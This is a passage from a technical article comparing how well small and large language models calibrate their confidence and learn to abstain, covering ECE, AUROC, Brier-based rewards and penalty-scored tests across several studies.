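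The choice of questions can change which model appears better calibrated. On the whole of LifeEval, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower ECE than the 70B model (0.142 against 0.185) because it was less confident. When the comparison included only responses that showed no sign of the model having memorised the life tables, the 8B model had the higher ECE (0.116 against 0.093). However, this filter left a different set of questions for each model, and the 70B model's set was easier than before, raising its average score from 54% to 66%.

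### Ranking answers, from 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1

Kapikiran and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that small models can match large ones on AUROC, which does not depend on the overall level of confidence. They tested Ministral 3 3B, Gemma 4 E4B (effectively 4 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 9B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. The questions came from TruthfulQA, MMLU (a general academic test) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions).

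The researchers compared nine ways of scoring confidence. P(True) uses a single answer, while the other eight have the model write four. Two of those eight use the probability of the answer's text, with or without an adjustment for length. In the other six, the model picks the best answer from a list, judges answers one at a time, or does both. Some versions add "none of the above" to the list and lower the confidence score if the model gives that option a high probability. Adding this option improved AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons across GPT-4.1 and the 3B model.

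Each table cell lists the results for TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, in that order. Accuracy is measured on the single answer used in P(True).

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC with P(True) | Best AUROC of nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65%, 56%, 42% | 0.708, 0.622, 0.639 | 0.708, 0.622, 0.670 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60%, 60%, 40% | 0.509, 0.506, 0.500 | 0.692, 0.649, 0.743 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61%, 48%, 31% | 0.731, 0.663, 0.675 | 0.731, 0.689, 0.693 |
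| Gemma 4 E4B | 48%, 38%, 19% | 0.712, 0.668, 0.669 | 0.734, 0.697, 0.696 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 36%, 35%, 20% | 0.572, 0.669, 0.652 | 0.618, 0.719, 0.736 |

Accuracy broadly falls as the models get smaller, but the best AUROC does not. The 3B model's best AUROC is well below GPT-4.1's on TruthfulQA but higher on the other two tests. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that smaller models can assess their own answers as reliably as much larger ones.

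The AUROC for each model and test comes from the best of nine methods, chosen after seeing the results. The highest of nine noisy scores tends to be too high, and a user would have to choose a method in advance. But this does not explain the result. When both models use the same method, the 3B model has the higher AUROC in 20 of 27 cases: four of nine on TruthfulQA, all nine on MMLU and seven of nine on MedMCQA.

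The mixture of model families is a more serious problem. The researchers chose models from different families so that the results would not depend on one series, but as a result, models that differ in size also differ in training data and methods. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same trivia questions and found AUROCs from 0.760 to 0.847. That range is about as wide as the gaps between the 3B model and GPT-4.1, although the four models are almost the same size. The commit-abstain study compared two sizes within each of five families, and the larger model had the higher AUROC every time, though the task was to recognise unanswerable questions.

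P(True) may also work differently in different models. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5 on every test, but the probability the model assigned to its own text had an AUROC of 0.743 on MedMCQA. The P(True) prompt asked whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a correct but uninformative answer could also get a low score.

The study also reports neither ECE nor a Brier score, so it can't show that the small models' confidence matched their accuracy.

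### How different errors change AUROC

AUROC also depends on which questions a model gets wrong. Suppose two models take a test with 30 common questions and 70 obscure ones. Both are more confident on the common questions, but within each group, their confidence is unrelated to whether their answers are right.

| Model | Common questions right | Obscure questions right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
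| Small | 15 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0.91 |
| Large | 30 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 0.73 |

The small model scores much higher because nearly all its errors are on questions that are easy to recognise as obscure. The large model has learned half the obscure facts, but its confidence doesn't distinguish them from the half it hasn't learned. Having learned none of them is again an advantage, this time on AUROC, which seemed to be independent of accuracy. A different pattern of errors can favour the large model. If it got all the common questions right and all the obscure ones wrong, its AUROC would be 1.

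Psychologists have the same difficulty in comparing people. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) examined 17 measures of how well people judge their own performance and found that all the traditional ones depend strongly on how well people do the task. Dividing a person's score by the score expected at their level of task performance largely solves this. Cacioli argues that the standard version of this ratio doesn't work for open questions because it requires a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli instead measures the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that a model's confidence removes. This measure ranked these four models in the same order as AUROC.

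Grading errors exaggerated the relationship between accuracy and confidence in earlier versions of Cacioli's study. Those versions reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. One proposed reason was that a strong model's remaining errors are near-misses, which are harder to detect. But the automatic scorer had rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1 to −0.80 on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

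Kapikiran and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models they were testing, to grade whether answers matched the reference. Because it compares meanings, it should grade longer answers more accurately. But they do not report checking its grades against human ones, and if its error rate differed between models, that could skew the comparison.

### What a fair comparison needs

Across well-known model families and tests, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between calibration scores and accuracy, so more accurate models tended to have lower error. It argues that researchers should compare models with accuracy held constant. The Brier score shows why. If *a* is a model's accuracy, its score is

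$$\text{Brier}=a\,B_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,B_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average squared errors on its right and wrong answers. Suppose two models both state 90% whenever they are right and 80% whenever they are wrong. The two errors are then 0.01 and 0.64. A model with 90% accuracy scores 0.073 and one with 30% accuracy scores 0.451, although both separate their right answers from their wrong ones perfectly.

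One remedy is to match the questions to each model's ability, for example by choosing ones it has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. Researchers would have to estimate those chances from separate attempts, before grading the answers used to measure calibration. Discarding a model's wrong answers until the accuracies matched would distort its ECE. Model S states 10% confidence on every question and gets 10 out of 100 right. If we discarded 80 of its 90 wrong answers, its accuracy would rise to 50% and its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.40, with no change in the model.

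Matching questions to each model's ability would give the small model common facts and the large one obscure facts, so a good study would also compare the models on shared questions, grouped by each model's chance of success. If both models state 80% confidence on questions they get right 30% of the time, they are equally overconfident on those questions, even if one faces more of them. The models should come from one family with the same post-training, and the researchers should decide in advance how to measure confidence. They should report ECE, AUROC and Brier skill before and after rescaling.

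One of Michael and colleagues' tests, HaluEval, holds accuracy constant. They gave every model the same 1,790 answers, 52% of which were correct, told it that the answers were its own, and asked how likely each was to be correct. Llama 3.1 8B stated 71% on average and had an ECE of 0.20, while the 70B model stated 64% and had an ECE of 0.14. The larger model's lower ECE can't come from answering more questions correctly. But bigger or newer models were not always better calibrated. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% and had the highest ECE of all eleven models, at 0.45. Each question also came with a background passage, so the test measures how well a model checks an answer against a text more than how well it recognises gaps in what it has learned.

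## Whether training can calibrate a small model

If a fair comparison still found a small model worse calibrated than a large one, the cause could be its size or its training. A model with too few parameters to judge its own answers would need more of them, but if post-training had distorted its confidence, different post-training might be enough. Base models help separate these explanations because they show how well small models are calibrated before post-training. Experiments that reward calibration or abstention then show how far training can improve calibration.

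### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

The token probabilities of base models are well calibrated at nearly every size, but in free text a model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures confidence in the meaning of an answer.

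They sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped the ones that meant the same thing, using a second model where simple text matching was not enough. The largest group is taken as the answer, and its share of the replies is the confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the answer is Paris and the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

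Pretraining scores only single tokens, so it is not obvious why it should produce this kind of calibration. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's replies share a meaning, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely. As in the rescaling argument, training should lead to this improvement if the network is capable of it.

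As with longer texts in that argument, the model has to adjust its first word, perhaps "It's" or "The", according to where each opening is likely to lead. It therefore has to predict, from the question alone, what mix of meanings its own replies will have. The theory expects semantic calibration under three conditions:

- The model learned by predicting text with cross-entropy loss.
- It can easily learn to predict the mix of meanings in its own replies before it starts writing.
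- The questions resemble its training data.

The model does not have to know the right answer to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left, but they have only weaker theorems and experiments to support the claim that training finds the improvements a network can easily learn.

The researchers tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, a trivia test and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five solved examples. When the models answered directly, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including those with 1 billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error also did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale because companies rarely publish training details. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions,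 including the one by Kadavath and colleagues, had found that larger base models were better calibrated.

One result does suggest that a model's size can limit its calibration. To test the second condition, the researchers trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the mix of final answers to grade-school maths problems from the question alone. Calibration was poor where this prediction was hard. The prediction was hard when the models reasoned step by step. When they had to answer in full sentences, it was hard only for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

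These findings fill a gap in OpenAI's argument. On one reading of the Māori example, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge only has to spread its probabilities over many answers, and a simple rule could then make it abstain. A small base model gets very few SimpleQA questions right, so if it is calibrated there, its most common answer to a question must usually make up only a small share of its replies. This is the spread that the argument requires.

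The support is weaker for Māori itself. The theory predicts that a model will be calibrated on two kinds of question at once only if it can tell them apart and each makes up a reasonable share of the training data. A small model trained on very little Māori may meet neither requirement. Model S also showed that a low calibration error doesn't guarantee discrimination.

### What post-training does to this confidence

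OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known example of post-training worsening calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model at the time, so the problem is not limited to small models.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in whole answers when they compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second had also learned to imitate example conversations, still with cross-entropy loss. The third had additional training by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. The third was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. All three have 7 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. The researchers' theory suggests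 that post-training can harm calibration because it often replaces cross-entropy with an objective that has no built-in reward for accurate probabilities.

The researchers found that most of the miscalibration in the assistants they tested was overconfidence. An overconfident model's calibration error can be at most 100% minus its accuracy, so less accurate assistants can have larger calibration errors. Apart from that limit, the researchers saw little relationship between accuracy and calibration.

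Reasoning step by step can also worsen calibration, even in a base model, because the model can't predict its final answer before it has done the work. Base models that reasoned this way on grade-school maths were underconfident. Their most common answer to a question was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 replies.

A small model can have a good measure of its own confidence after pretraining and lose it in post-training. But estimating that confidence takes dozens of replies per question, so a practical assistant would need to express it in a single reply.

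### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Wu and colleagues tried to calibrate Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on about 17,000 maths problems and no factual questions.

Their first method put a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and told the model to answer only if its confidence was above *t*. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost *t*/(1 − *t*). The threshold varied at random from problem to problem, in the hope that the model would learn to adjust its caution to match.

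In preliminary runs, the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold *t*. It abstained too much even at *t* = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at *t* = 1. The ratio of right to wrong answers did not rise with the threshold. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the noise that varying the threshold adds to training.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe a more specific problem with this kind of training, which samples several replies to one prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. In their version, if every sampled reply attempts an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the scores equally, so it doesn't change which replies are reinforced. The usual form of the method, which standardises the scores within each group, would cancel the threshold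 in ByteDance's version too. This could help explain why the model ignored the threshold, but not why it abstained so much.

ByteDance's second method removes the threshold *t* from the prompt. The model gives an answer and a confidence *p*, and its reward is the average score it would earn over all possible thresholds by answering when *t* is at most *p* and abstaining otherwise.

To derive the reward, first put the scores on a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplying all three scores by 2(1 − *t*) and adding 2*t* − 1 gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for an abstention. At any given threshold below 1, this doesn't change which choice is best. Now average over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the answer is right, the reward is

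$$\int_0^p 1\,dt+\int_p^1(2t-1)\,dt=p+(p-p^2)=2p-p^2$$

The first integral covers the thresholds at which the model answers, and the second covers those at which it abstains. If the answer is wrong, the first integral becomes −*p* and the total is −*p*². Writing *v* = 1 for a right answer and *v* = 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit one formula:

$$R=2pv-p^2=v-(p-v)^2$$

The reward is therefore one point for being right, minus the squared error that the Brier score measures. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

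$$2pq-p^2=q^2-(p-q)^2$$

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. A model with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average by stating 40%, and −0.09 by stating 90%. It can also earn more by raising *q*, so the reward encourages accuracy as well as honesty.

### Results on mathematics

The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The researchers measured calibration with smoothed ECE, which blends answers of similar confidence instead of sorting them into fixed groups. The last two columns show how each model compares with a forecaster that always states the model's average accuracy. The researchers did not report this comparison, so it is calculated here from their figures.

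| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Brier | Constant forecaster's Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before this training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.206 | −1.90 |
| Qwen3 4B, rewarded only for right answers | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.231 | −1.25 |
| Qwen3 4B, Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.239 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.218 | 0.04 |

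Training with the Brier reward took the model's confidence from much worse than a constant guess to much better than one, without reducing its accuracy. GPT-5 solved far more of the problems, but its confidence was barely more useful than always stating 68%. The two models' AUROCs differ by about 0.20. A rough calculation that assumes one answer per problem gives a standard error of 0.06, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

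Wu and colleagues note that the small model's accuracy was close to 40%, near the difficult middle of the range. The result is therefore strong evidence that 4 billion parameters are enough for good calibration and discrimination on a familiar kind of task.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the researchers trained the small model to state its confidence on maths problems but only prompted GPT-5 to do so. The same training might improve a large model just as much. Even before the training, the small model's AUROC was about the same as GPT-5's.

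### A check on factual questions

The researchers then tested the same models on SimpleQA to see whether calibration learned from mathematics carried over to factual questions. They report that the small model's calibration error was similar to that of leading models, although it was much less accurate. The table again adds the constant forecaster.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Brier | Constant forecaster's Brier | Skill |
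|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before this training | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.058 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, Brier reward | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.055 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.436 | 0.248 | −0.76 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.664 | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.250 | −0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.783 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.213 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 | 0.178 | 0.246 | 0.28 |

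The trained model is right 5.8% of the time, so it could get a Brier score of 0.055, with no calibration error, by stating 5.8% for every answer. Even without an estimate of its accuracy, it could get 0.058 by stating 0% every time. Its actual score of 0.341 is about six times as high as either, though it is better than Gemini's and close to Grok's. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that clearly beats the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy.

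If the small model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 52%, down from 88% before training. That was still far too high for questions it almost always got wrong. Perhaps it carried over a level of confidence that suited the maths problems, many of which it could solve.

The effect on abstention is just as large. The study also reports how often each model would make the right decision if it answered when its confidence was at least 50% and abstained otherwise. The trained model would be right 54.0% of the time, while abstaining on every question would be right 94.2% of the time. Since the model had the right answer to only 5.8% of the questions, withheld right answers can explain only a small part of its 46.0% of bad decisions, and it would give a wrong answer to at least 40% of the questions. GPT-5 would make the right decision 72.9% of the time, compared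 with 56.2% for always abstaining.

By the same check, the small model did better than constant abstention on BeyondAIME, making the right decision 78.2% of the time when always abstaining would have been right 60.5% of the time. The training therefore worked well on the subject it covered, but the results were poor in absolute terms on a subject it didn't cover.

The same weakness was more severe in another version of the experiment. The reinforcement-learning method trains a second network, called the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will receive. When the critic's prediction was used as the confidence measure, it had the lowest smoothed ECE of any method on BeyondAIME, at 0.061. But its error on SimpleQA was 0.665, worse than that of the model trained to state its confidence.

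These results weaken the arguments on both sides. If OpenAI's argument were right, SimpleQA should have been easy for the small model, as it should have been for GPT-4o mini. But the small model often failed to indicate when it lacked an answer, even after training that rewarded honest reports of confidence.

The small model's discrimination on SimpleQA improved from an AUROC of 0.561 to 0.704 without any training on facts, overtaking Gemini and Grok. At least part of its earlier weakness must therefore have come from its training, not from a lack of parameters. GPT-5 was still well ahead at 0.838, but the study can't show whether this is due to its size or to how OpenAI trained it.

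### One training recipe at six sizes

A better test of size would compare several models trained in the same way. *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Cerebras Systems and Inception42, comes close. It describes six models for Arabic and English, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, all adapted from an existing family by the same sequence of training stages. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

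The team measured how often each model abstained on the questions it did not answer correctly. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, every model abstained on at least 80% of these questions in English and 68% in Arabic. The team also used AA-Omniscience, a factual test covering 42 topics. The table shows the share of each outcome on that test, calculated from the published accuracy and abstention figures. Its last two columns show the abstention rates on SimpleQA Verified.

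| Parameters | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered | SimpleQA Verified, English | SimpleQA Verified, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 4.8% | 81.0% | 14.2% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| 3.7B | 15.2% | 59.7% | 25.2% | 38% | 88% | 84% |
| 7B | 14.8% | 69.2% | 16.0% | 48% | 84% | 68% |
| 32B | 15.2% | 72.7% | 12.2% | 55% | 91% | 70% |
| 36B (4B in use) | 16.5% | 67.3% | 16.2% | 51% | 89% | 83% |
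| 375B (23B in use) | 20.5% | 65.7% | 13.8% | 60% | 94% | 77% |

Even the smallest model usually abstained when it could not give the right answer, so a tendency to say "I don't know" does not require many parameters. On AA-Omniscience, the 0.9B model gave about as many wrong answers as the 375B model, but when it answered, it was right only a quarter of the time, compared with 60% for the 375B model.

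Part of that difference comes from the smallest model having less knowledge. Its pretraining also used 5 trillion tokens, compared with 15 to 22 trillion for the others, so the models differ in more than size. The tests recorded only whether a model abstained, so they can't show how well its confidence would rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct.

Larger Jais models did much better on HalluScore, a related test of 621 Arabic questions, 266 of which have a false or unanswerable premise. Accuracy rose from 28% for the 0.9B model to 71% for the 375B model. Detecting a false premise requires knowledge of the subject, which general caution can't replace.

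The results for other families suggest that training has a greater effect on abstention than size does. On SimpleQA Verified in English, the Qwen3.5 models abstained on less than 10% of the questions they failed to answer correctly, at every size from 2 to 397 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on less than 1%. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the rate fell as size increased, from 83% and 70% for the two smallest models (effectively 2 and 4 billion parameters) to 15% at 12 billion and 11% at 31 billion. This pattern fits OpenAI's argument, but the Jais models don't show it, and Google may have trained its smallest models differently.

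The Jais models' caution also depends on their effort setting. All the figures above come from high-effort mode, in which the models reason at length before replying. In low-effort mode, all six models abstained on less than 3% of the SimpleQA Verified questions they did not answer correctly. A model can therefore be very cautious or hardly cautious at all with the same parameters. The Jais team did not isolate which part of the training produced the behaviour.

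Early in their work, Terven and colleagues also applied a similar reward to models of different sizes. A right answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one lost *t* and an abstention earned 0. These are the average scores on two sets of factual questions, at thresholds (*t*) of 60% and 80%.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.034 | −0.043 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.034 | −0.037 |

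All three models did much better than versions trained with a reward that gave no credit for abstaining. On TriviaQA, for example, the improvement was 0.13 for Qwen3 1.7B and 0.17 for Qwen3 14B. But neither small model beat a policy of abstaining on every question on either test, and the 14B model did so only on TriviaQA. This fits the view that it is easier to train a small model to stop guessing than to teach it which questions to answer. The researchers warn against attributing the differences to size, partly because Qwen3 1.7B had an extra round of training on examples first.

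### Right answers lost to caution

A model trained to abstain can also start to withhold facts it knows. The scores in the *Jais 3* report show that this happened at every size. SimpleQA's usual F-score combines the share of all questions a model gets right, *c*, with its accuracy on the questions it attempts. If it attempts a share *a* of the questions,

$$F=\frac{2c}{1+a}$$

When the Jais models were switched to low effort, they attempted more questions and their F-scores rose. Both can rise only if the number of correct answers rises too, so every model got more questions right when it was less cautious, although some of the extra right answers may have been lucky guesses.

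The formula also shows that the 375B model was extremely cautious in high-effort mode. Its F-score of 5.5% on the English questions means that it got about 3% of them right and 6% wrong, and abstained on 91%. Qwen3.5 397B, a model of similar size that rarely abstains, got about 55% right. Some of that gap must come from a difference in knowledge, since Qwen was also more accurate on AA-Omniscience (34% against 21%). The 0.9B Jais model got about 0.5% right and 19% wrong. It could answer few questions correctly, so abstaining lost it far fewer right answers than it lost the 375B model, as the Māori argument implies.

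The drawbacks of training also depend on which responses the reward penalises. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on both answerable and unanswerable questions, such as maths problems with a missing condition. On an unanswerable question, the model got points for saying "I don't know" and more for explaining what was missing. On an answerable question, it scored 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

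| Model | Abstained on the unanswerable | Abstained on the answerable | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No penalty for abstaining on the answerable | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, not trained in this way | 56.9% | 11.5% | 71.9% |

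After the full training, the 3B model recognised unanswerable questions better than the 32B model did, and the share of answerable questions it declined rose by less than 2 percentage points. Liang and colleagues describe that increase as modest. However, the model's accuracy was about 10 points lower than that of the version trained without unanswerable questions. When trained without the penalty for needless abstention, the model declined more than a third of answerable questions.

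The 3B model seems to have had much of the ability to abstain before training. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%.

Learning to spot defective questions is different from learning to recognise gaps in one's own knowledge. When the model can't solve an answerable question, it gets a higher reward for a wrong answer than for "I don't know". The experiment supports the claim that training can matter more than size for spotting defective questions, but its reward works against calibration on facts the model hasn't learned.

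Penalising wrong answers more heavily can instead make a model abstain on problems it can solve. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and lost a set number of points for a wrong answer. When the penalty was below a critical level, the model kept answering, even on most problems where its earlier success rate was too low to justify an attempt. Slightly above that level, it abstained selectively, on 11% of the problems it had often failed before training and 1% of the rest. At four times the critical level, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. Whether it answered therefore depended partly on its overall performance, not only on its chance of solving a given problem.

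Some evidence suggests that larger models lose less performance when they learn to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a moderate reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models.

Developers can also train a separate model to judge the answers and leave the answering model unchanged. Terven and colleagues did this in their main experiment, training a copy of Qwen3 14B to judge whether the original's answers were right. On TriviaQA, they compared this judge with the original model's own P(True) score after Platt scaling. Averaged over two thresholds for accepting an answer, using the judge raised the share of questions with an accepted answer from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.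 Reinforcement learning on the answering model itself gave no consistent gain.

With both the judge and ByteDance's 4B model, the ability to rank answers carried over to new questions better than the level of confidence did. The researchers trained the judge only on TriviaQA, but its AUROC on NQ-Open was still 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the original score. However, they had also set its level of confidence on TriviaQA, and 43% of the NQ-Open answers it let through were wrong, so it scored slightly lower than it would have by always abstaining. Platt scaling could correct the level of confidence for a subject the developer had planned for, but not for an unexpected question.

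## What each side predicts when wrong answers are penalised

Overconfidence doesn't lower a model's score on a test that counts only right answers, because a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. If the test also subtracts points for errors, an overconfident model can score lower than a program that always replies "I don't know". The two sides therefore predict different scores for small models when errors are penalised.

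### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model has a chance *q* of being right, answering earns it on average

$$q-(1-q)L$$

This is above zero when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). That value is the confidence threshold *t*, and solving for the penalty gives

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns the scores back into 1, 0 and −*L*.

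A model's total score is therefore positive only if the fraction of its answers that are right exceeds *t*. A model that is right 60% of the time when it answers gains points at a penalty of 1 and loses points at a penalty of 3, however often it abstains.

The table shows the average score per question under the rule for the first section's two models, S and L, and for their overconfident versions. S gets 10 of 100 questions right and is always 10% confident. L gets 50 right and is either 90% or 10% confident in each answer.

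| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| S, but stating 90% throughout | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| L, but stating 100% or 80% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |

At a penalty of 1, correcting S's overconfidence raises its score from −0.80 to 0. Even if S could pick out its ten right answers, it would score only 0.10. Good calibration can therefore raise a weak model's score to about zero, but only more knowledge can raise it much further. A model that knows more can still score badly if it is overconfident. At a penalty of 3, the inflated version of L scores lower than the corrected S, although L knows five times as much.

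### Two sets of predictions

OpenAI says only that it "can be easier" for a small model to know its limits, and the researchers who find small models overconfident mostly report calibration, not scores that penalise wrong answers. The predictions below are therefore inferences from the two arguments.

| | If small models have it easier | If small models have it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a high penalty | About zero, because they abstain | Well below zero |
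| Response to a stated penalty | They guess when errors are free and abstain when errors are costly | They answer about as often at every penalty |
| Hallucination rate | No higher than in large models | Higher than in large models |
| Abstentions | Mostly on questions they would get wrong | Often on questions they would get right |

A model's abstention rate can correctly stay the same even as the penalty rises. Model S should abstain at any penalty above 1/9, so it should abstain on every question at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. For a model that knows very little, comparing no penalty with a penalty of 1 is more informative.

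A negative score is also weak evidence that size is the problem unless larger models do better on the same test.

### Large models under a stated penalty

Most tests that penalise errors do not mention the penalty in the question, so the model cannot adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state in the question how errors and abstentions will be scored. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, much as students do in exams with different marking schemes.

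Four frontier models answered the SimpleQA questions, first as written and then with a rubric that set a confidence threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%. These thresholds correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

| Model | Right, no rubric | Score at penalty 1, no rubric | Score at penalty 1, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
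| Grok 4 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rubric helped all four models at a penalty of 1. They also abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by abstaining on every question. When the rubric set the threshold at 75%, more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong.

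In a simple check, each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With the rubric stated, this raised every model's score at every penalty. GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Without a rubric, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, and Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that prevents many errors.

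The experiment used default settings and was not meant to rank the models, but it shows that a negative score at a high penalty does not indicate that a model is small.

### Small models under a stated penalty

The nearest equivalent for small models is *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which announced payoffs to Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B and commercial models of undisclosed size. Its main test was PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, many about obscure people and things. When a model abstained, it also had to give its best guess, so the researchers could check whether the withheld answer was right.

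In one version, the prompt specified 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets the threshold at 50% if an abstention counts as 0. Another version added 0.4 points for "I don't know". Answering then gives a higher expected score only if *q* − (1 − *q*) is above 0.4, so the threshold rises to 70%.

| Model | Answered, 50% → 70% threshold | Right when it answered, 50% → 70% threshold | Score at the 50% threshold |
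|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 64% → 57% | 24.6% → 26.4% | −0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% → 78% | 30.9% → 35.0% | −0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% → 62% | 50.8% → 53.4% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85% → 84% | 61.2% → 60.5% | 0.19 |

The scores are calculated from the published shares. Both small models score well below zero, as those who think smaller models are harder to calibrate would predict. The models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, and they would have lost few right answers because they knew so little.

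The results fit less well with the prediction that small models ignore the threshold. When the threshold rose, the share of questions answered fell by 15 percentage points for Llama, 7 for Qwen, 6 for GPT-4o mini and 1 for Gemini. Llama's adjustment was still far too small, since only about a third of its answers were right when 70% needed to be under the announced payoffs.

The size of an announced penalty can matter little. In one test, Zong and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100, at which point a model maximises its expected score by answering only when it is more than 99% confident. The model still answered 69% of the questions, and about 42% of its answers were wrong at both penalties. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much stronger effect, so a model may respond more to the mention of a reward for "I don't know" than to the confidence threshold that the payoffs imply. The paper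 calls this model GPT-5 mini, but an appendix gives its identifier as gpt-5.5, so it may have been a larger model.

### Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience

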